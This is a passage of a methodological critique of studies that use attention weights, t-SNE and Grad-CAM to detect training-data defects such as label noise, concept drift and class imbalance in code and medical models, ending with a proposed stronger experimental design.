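The accuracy losses don't depend on interpreting a picture. The table shows these losses for bug prediction, where the study also tested CodeBERTJIT, a transformer-based model. Recall is the share of bug-introducing changes that a model catches.

| Models | DeepJIT accuracy | DeepJIT recall | CodeBERTJIT accuracy | CodeBERTJIT recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.1% | 71.0% | 89.6% | 56.7% |
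| Many neurons stopped learning | 69.2% | 67.9% | 84.9% | 52.2% |
| Vanishing gradients | 64.1% | 60.3% | 80.2% | 46.3% |
| High training error | 65.9% | 61.9% | 81.9% | 48.8% |

Gradients vanish when they shrink so much on the way back through the network that the early layers hardly learn. In the affected models, gradients were about a million times smaller at the input end than at the output end, compared with about a hundred times smaller in models trained on clean data.

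The table groups models by symptom, so it doesn't show how much damage each data defect did. Gradients vanished in 83% of the DeepJIT models trained on imbalanced data, but also in 37% of those trained with label noise and 17% of those trained with concept drift. Grouping by symptom may also exaggerate the damage, since it leaves out models that showed no symptoms after training on the same defective data.

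Recall is more informative than accuracy here. DeepJIT's baseline had a precision of 19.4%, so about one in five of its warnings was correct. Together with its recall and accuracy, this implies that only about 8% of the changes introduced a bug, so always predicting "no bug" would be about 92% accurate, far above DeepJIT's 73.1%.

Leaving out preparation steps also did harm. DCCNN's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 84.2% in models whose weights became extreme after such an omission.

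The logs separate clean from defective data quite well. On six further datasets, Shah and colleagues found biases close to zero in 82% of the code models trained on defective data and in 5% of those trained on clean data. For vanishing gradients in bug prediction, the figures were 87% and 8%. They also built DataGuardian, a program that monitors training for such symptoms. In tests on three defective datasets, it identified the problem and its cause in 11 or 12 of 15 runs. They don't report how often it raised false alarms on clean data, which a developer would need to know before letting it interrupt training.

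### Attention under label noise

For the visualizations, the researchers chose the defect that had affected the most models in each task. For LineVul this was label noise. For each of two datasets, Devign and BigVul, they trained 15 models on clean labels and 15 on noisy ones, then averaged the attention scores within each group.

In models trained on clean Devign labels, the high scores included 88.9 for `uint16_t`, a type of whole number, and 82.2 for `le16_to_cpu`, which converts numbers between storage formats. Mistakes with such conversions can cause vulnerabilities. In models trained on noisy labels, newlines scored 54.2 and the ordinary keyword `static` scored 50.8. Shah and colleagues concluded that label noise made the models less able to focus on code that matters for security.

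An attention weight can't exceed 1, so a score of 88.9 needs explaining. The study adds up the attention that a token receives from all the tokens in the function, which is the sum of a column in the attention table:

$$c_j=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij},\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}c_j=1$$

Whether 88.9 means the model gave `uint16_t` unusual attention depends on how many heads went into the score. In a single head, each of the $n$ rows adds up to 1, so the whole table adds up to $n$ and the average column adds up to 1. A score of 88.9 would then be 88.9 times the average. If the score adds up the 12 heads of one layer, the average is 12 and 88.9 is about seven times that. If it adds up all 144 heads, the average is 144 and 88.9 is below it.

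Padding can also change the scale. Software often extends short functions to a fixed length, such as 512 tokens, by adding blank tokens. If the sum includes the rows for those blanks, the average real token in a 128-token function scores 4 per head instead of 1.

Long names may also have an advantage over a newline, because LineVul splits rare words into several tokens. Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022) give the example of the function name `unPremulSkImageToPremul`, which becomes eight tokens. A score for the whole name has to combine the tokens' scores, and adding them up would favour long names.

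Even with a clear scale, the scores do not establish a shift from `uint16_t` to newlines. The examples quoted for the two groups are different tokens, but showing a shift requires comparing the same token's scores, in the same functions, before and after adding label noise. Some examples are also very specific, such as `rds6_inc_info_copy`, the name of a single networking function, which had one of the highest scores after training on clean BigVul labels. Averaging over 15 models reduces the effect of random starting points, but it doesn't make a few functions representative of the dataset.

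Newlines may be attention sinks, like BERT's separator tokens, which received over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019). *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) similarly found that names and separators received the most attention in code, while data types received very little. By that standard, the high score for `uint16_t` is more surprising than the high score for newlines. It could reflect something useful that the model learned from clean labels, or the way the program combined the pieces of the word.

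A newline could also be a real shortcut. The number of newlines roughly indicates a function's length, and if vulnerable functions tend to be longer, a model could use length to predict the label. C is especially well suited to testing this, because replacing most newlines with spaces doesn't change what a program does (the exceptions include newlines that end single-line comments or preprocessor directives). If the replacement changes the predictions of models trained on noisy labels much more than those of models trained on clean ones, the noise has made the models depend on layout.

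*Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* (2023) measures attention more carefully by scoring every head and layer separately against the potentially vulnerable statements in each program. If those statements contain ten tokens, it compares them with the ten tokens that receive the most attention, and divides the number of tokens the two sets share by the number of distinct tokens across both. Five shared tokens would give 5/15, or 0.33. Separate scores keep a specialised head from being hidden in an average, and the same reference tokens are used for every model. The score measures only overlap, so a high score would not show that the model's answer depended on those tokens.

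### The cost of a t-SNE plot under concept drift

For duplicate bug reports, Shah and colleagues compared 30 DCCNN models trained on clean data with 30 trained on data with concept drift. They plotted two of the network's dense layers, which combine all the features from the previous layer. Duplicates and non-duplicates were clearly separated in the plots for clean data, while the plots for drifted data had fragmented clusters and a blurred boundary.

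They supported this visual judgement with the t-SNE cost, the Kullback-Leibler divergence described earlier. Its mean rose from 0.26 for clean data to 0.32 for drifted data in one layer, and from 0.14 to 0.24 in the next. They interpreted the increases as a sign of noisier representations.

The cost measures how well a plot fits its own data, but not how well the classes separate, because it is calculated without class labels. In the earlier example with two distant pairs of points, drawing the pairs ten units apart gave a cost of 0.02. That cost would be the same whether the classes were perfectly separate, with two duplicates in one pair and two non-duplicates in the other, or completely mixed, with one of each in both pairs.

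The cost can even be 0 when the classes are not separated at all. Three equidistant points fit exactly into a plane as a triangle, so the cost is 0 whatever their labels. Conversely, two classes could be far apart while each forms a cloud too complicated for a flat plot to show accurately. That plot would have a high cost but clearly separated colours.

The cost also depends on the perplexity, the number of points and how well the optimisation went, so it can change without any drift. A comparison needs to keep the settings and the number of points the same. The next layer's lower cost does not show that the layer separates duplicates better, because it may just have fewer dimensions, which would make it easier to plot.

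The cost could be indirectly informative. A classifier that has learned its task may compress each class into a simple shape, which t-SNE can draw at a lower cost. But a network that has memorised its training examples can do the same, so a network with a lower cost would still need to be tested on new data.

The researchers could measure separation by applying the nearest-neighbour check described earlier to each of the 60 models, using the embeddings of the same held-out pairs of bug reports. They could then see whether the 30 numbers for clean data and the 30 for drifted data differ by more than the usual variation between runs, which the published means don't show.

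Colouring the dots by date would be more useful for diagnosing drift. If overlapping duplicates and non-duplicates mostly come from different years, the meaning of similar reports may have changed. If they come from the same year, label noise or a difficult task is more likely. The developer could check this by training on reports from one period and testing on several later ones.

### Grad-CAM under class imbalance

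Class imbalance had its clearest effects on bug prediction, so Shah and colleagues used Grad-CAM to compare models trained on imbalanced and balanced data for that task. They call the data metric-based, but the Grad-CAM results are for words in the code and commit messages of two projects, OpenStack and Qt.

| Project and training data | Examples of high scores | Examples of low scores |
|---|---|---|
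| OpenStack, imbalanced | `audit_location_generator` (0.999), `i62ce43a330d7ae94eda4` (0.996) | `if` (0.002), `return` (0.004) |
| OpenStack, balanced | `xenapinfs-glance-integration` (0.992), `regressions` (0.992), `vendordata` (0.987) | None quoted |
| Qt, imbalanced | `Q_OBJECT_FAKE` (0.998), `qAsConst` (0.995) | `delete` (0.005), `nullptr` (0.004) |
| Qt, balanced | `override` (0.992), `delete` (0.991) | None quoted |

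They concluded that imbalanced data had led the models to associate bugs with rare or overly specific words, and that models trained on balanced data learned more widely applicable concepts. The long string beginning with `i62ce` looks like an identifier for one change, which would be useless for predicting bugs in new changes.

However, `xenapinfs-glance-integration` and `vendordata` are each also specific to one codebase. A person who knows which model produced a list can explain almost any word in it. For example, `audit_location_generator` might have seemed relevant if it had appeared on the balanced list. A fairer test would show programmers lists from both kinds of model without saying which is which and ask them to rate each word.

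The low score for `if` is weak evidence too. In a chart of the same analysis, basic programming words score about 0.17 to 0.18 whether the model's training was balanced or imbalanced, so these words don't distinguish the two. The chart's values also don't match the 0.002 in the text.

Comparing the same word's score under both conditions is more informative. In Qt, the score for `delete` rose from 0.005 to 0.991. `deprecationwarning` and `QObject` scored about 0.99 after balanced training and between 0.14 and 0.18 after imbalanced training. Differences this large suggest that the training data changed the heatmaps. In *Data Quality Antipatterns for Software Analytics*, Bhatia, Lin and colleagues (2024) likewise found that data defects moderately changed the interpretation of models that predict software bugs.

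The meaning of the scores is less clear. Shah and colleagues call them probabilities, which Grad-CAM does not produce. The study's formulas include no rescaling, so scores could exceed 1, yet all the quoted scores lie between 0 and 1. The researchers don't say whether they rescaled each input separately. If they did, a score of 0.996 would mean only that the word's score was near the highest in its own change.

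Grad-CAM heatmaps can also be misleading for networks like DeepJIT, because these networks usually keep only the highest value in each feature map. Suppose a map has the values 5, 4, 0 and 0 for four words, and the class score is the highest value. The gradient is 1 for the first word and 0 for the others, so Grad-CAM gives the map a weight of 0.25. After rescaling, the heatmap has 1 for the first word and 0.8 for the second, even though changing the second word's value to 0 would leave the score at 5.

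An easy way to test the identifier is to replace `i62ce43a330d7ae94eda4` with another random string of the same form, and then to delete it. If neither changes the prediction, the highlight was misleading. If only deletion changes it, the model may respond to the presence of any unfamiliar word. If replacement changes it, the model may have memorised that particular identifier.

### Why the three pictures do not support one another

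Shah and colleagues say that they combined the pictures with measurements of gradients, weights and biases to reduce the risk of a biased interpretation. That is reasonable within one task. But the pictures do not corroborate one another, because each tool examined a different model with a different defect:

| Tool | Model and task | Data defect | What would test the interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
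| Attention weights | LineVul, vulnerabilities | Label noise | Replace newlines with spaces |
| t-SNE | DCCNN, duplicate bug reports | Concept drift | Measure separation in the embeddings |
| Grad-CAM | DeepJIT, bug-introducing changes | Class imbalance | Replace or delete highlighted words |

If the attention result turned out to be due to sinks, that wouldn't change how likely the Grad-CAM result is to be correct. The study also can't show which tool is best at revealing a given defect. Grad-CAM's contrast looks the most dramatic, but that could be due to class imbalance, DeepJIT or the scaling of the scores.

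### Grad-CAM and t-SNE on one medical model

Applying two tools to the same model makes their results easier to compare, but both interpretations can still be wrong. In *Attention-based Pin Site Image Classification in Orthopaedic Patients with External Fixators*, Wang, Fridberg and colleagues trained a convolutional network to recognise inflammation or infection where metal pins pass through a patient's skin. They cut 666 pictures of individual pins from 572 photographs, used 30% of the data for testing, and reported an F1 score of 0.927.

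In Wang and colleagues' examples, the Grad-CAM heatmaps covered the skin around the pin and mostly avoided the metal. In the t-SNE plots, the two classes formed distinct clusters for both training and test pictures. They took the heatmaps as evidence that the network extracts relevant features from the skin, and the plots as evidence that those features separate the classes.

Both pictures would look much the same if the network had learned to recognise patients. The researchers treated photographs of different parts of one patient's body as separate images, so the same person could appear in both the training and test data. A network that recognised someone's skin tone, or the lighting in their photographs, could reuse the diagnosis it had learned for that person. Grad-CAM would still highlight the skin and t-SNE would still separate the test pictures by diagnosis, so agreement between the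 tools would not reveal the mistake.

The choice of pictures may also have made the clusters neater. Two clinicians labelled the pictures, and the researchers excluded those that only one clinician considered inflamed or infected. This made the labels more reliable, but it also removed many of the cases most likely to lie between the clusters. The gap in the plot therefore doesn't show that the network could separate the borderline cases a doctor would see.

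The most important check would be to put all of a patient's photographs on the same side of the split. The researchers could also colour the t-SNE plot by patient and cover the highlighted skin to see whether the prediction changes. They report no deletion test, scrambled-label control or measure of separation in the original embeddings. They acknowledge that they could not determine the effects of lighting, skin colour or antibiotics, and that the labels reflect appearance rather than laboratory tests.

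### Repairing the data and retraining

In a smaller study of LineVul, *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2025), Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski used a version of integrated gradients to find suspicious features of BigVul, then changed the data and retrained the model.

LineVul correctly identified 937 of 1,055 vulnerable functions in the test data. The researchers added up the token scores in each line and counted the line as contributing if the total was positive. Only 62% of the lines marked as vulnerable contributed. In 39% of the functions, at least one comment contributed, although comments don't affect what a program does.

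The researchers give no figure for harmless lines of code, so these percentages alone are not strong evidence that LineVul relied on comments. If the signs of the scores were random, about half of all lines would have positive scores, and a function with two comments would have at least one with a positive score 75% of the time.

The retraining is better evidence. Al Debeyan and colleagues removed all comments, added corrected versions of vulnerable functions as harmless examples, and dropped vulnerable functions that differed from their corrected versions only in comments. LineVul's F1 score rose from 0.92 to 0.96, with little variation over ten evaluation runs, and the share of vulnerable lines that contributed rose from 62% to 68%.

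Their explanation, that the changes removed misleading patterns, is plausible but not the only one. LineVul reads only the first 512 tokens of a function, and more than two-thirds of the vulnerable lines came after that point. Removing comments makes room for more code, so the model may have improved because more of the vulnerable lines fit within the limit. Results from a version that could read 1,024 tokens support this possibility. The longer limit raised the F1 score from 0.92 to 0.94 on the original data but gave no improvement on the cleaned data, where functions were shorter.

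Replacing each comment with meaningless filler of the same length could separate the explanations, because it would remove what the comments say without letting the model see more code. The three changes to the data also need separate tests, all with the same test functions. The study mentions a common test set but compares a score on the original dataset with one on the cleaned dataset, so it is unclear how much the test itself changed.

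### A stronger design

The weaknesses of these studies suggest applying all three tools to one model and one known defect, though none of the studies tested this design. A transformer that detects vulnerabilities would be suitable because it has attention weights, its embeddings can be plotted with t-SNE, and Grad-CAM can use the token activations of its last block.

The researchers would begin with a dataset whose labels they had checked carefully, and train models on five versions of it:

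- The original data, with correct labels.
- The same functions, with 20% of the labels changed at random.
- The noisy version after experts review the 1,000 most suspicious labels and correct the wrong ones.
- The noisy version after experts do the same for 1,000 labels chosen at random.
- The same functions with all the labels scrambled.

The random review is a control for the repair. It would find about 200 wrong labels, while a good method for choosing suspicious labels might find 800. If both reviews improved the model equally, choosing the suspicious labels would have added little. The dataset stays the same size throughout, and every model is tested on the same held-out functions with correct labels.

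Each version needs several training runs. Suppose three clean models all give newlines less attention than three noisy ones. If the noise had no effect, the two groups would still separate completely, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time. With ten models in each group, the chance falls to about one in 92,000. Shah and colleagues already have fifteen runs per variant, so publishing each run's score would allow this comparison without new training.

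For attention and Grad-CAM, the researchers would remove the highest-scoring tokens and compare the effect with removing random tokens of the same kind. They would repeat this with at least two kinds of replacement. For t-SNE, they would measure how well the held-out functions separate in the original embeddings and use the plot only to choose examples to inspect. Grouping the heatmaps with Spectral Relevance Analysis could also help find unusual examples.

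The results would distinguish explanations that a single picture leaves open:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Newlines get equal attention in clean and noisy models | They are probably sinks, or attract attention for another reason unrelated to the noise |
| Noisy models attend more to newlines, but replacing newlines changes no predictions | The noise changed the attention map, but the models don't rely on newlines |
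| Replacing newlines changes predictions only in noisy models | The noise made the models rely on newlines |
| This reliance shrinks more after the targeted review than after the random one | The labels that the targeted review corrected contributed to it |
| Scrambled-label models also give tidy t-SNE plots of their training data | Tidy training plots can come from memorisation |

Agreement between the tools would still be weaker evidence than agreement between independent experiments. If Grad-CAM and t-SNE both use activations from the last block, an unusual activation could affect both pictures. Removing tokens and retraining on repaired data are other ways to test the model.

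Ten runs for each of the five versions would mean training 50 models, which many developers can't afford. Replacing newlines or a suspicious identifier requires only the existing model and a few hundred test inputs, so a developer can try that before deciding whether the picture justifies retraining.
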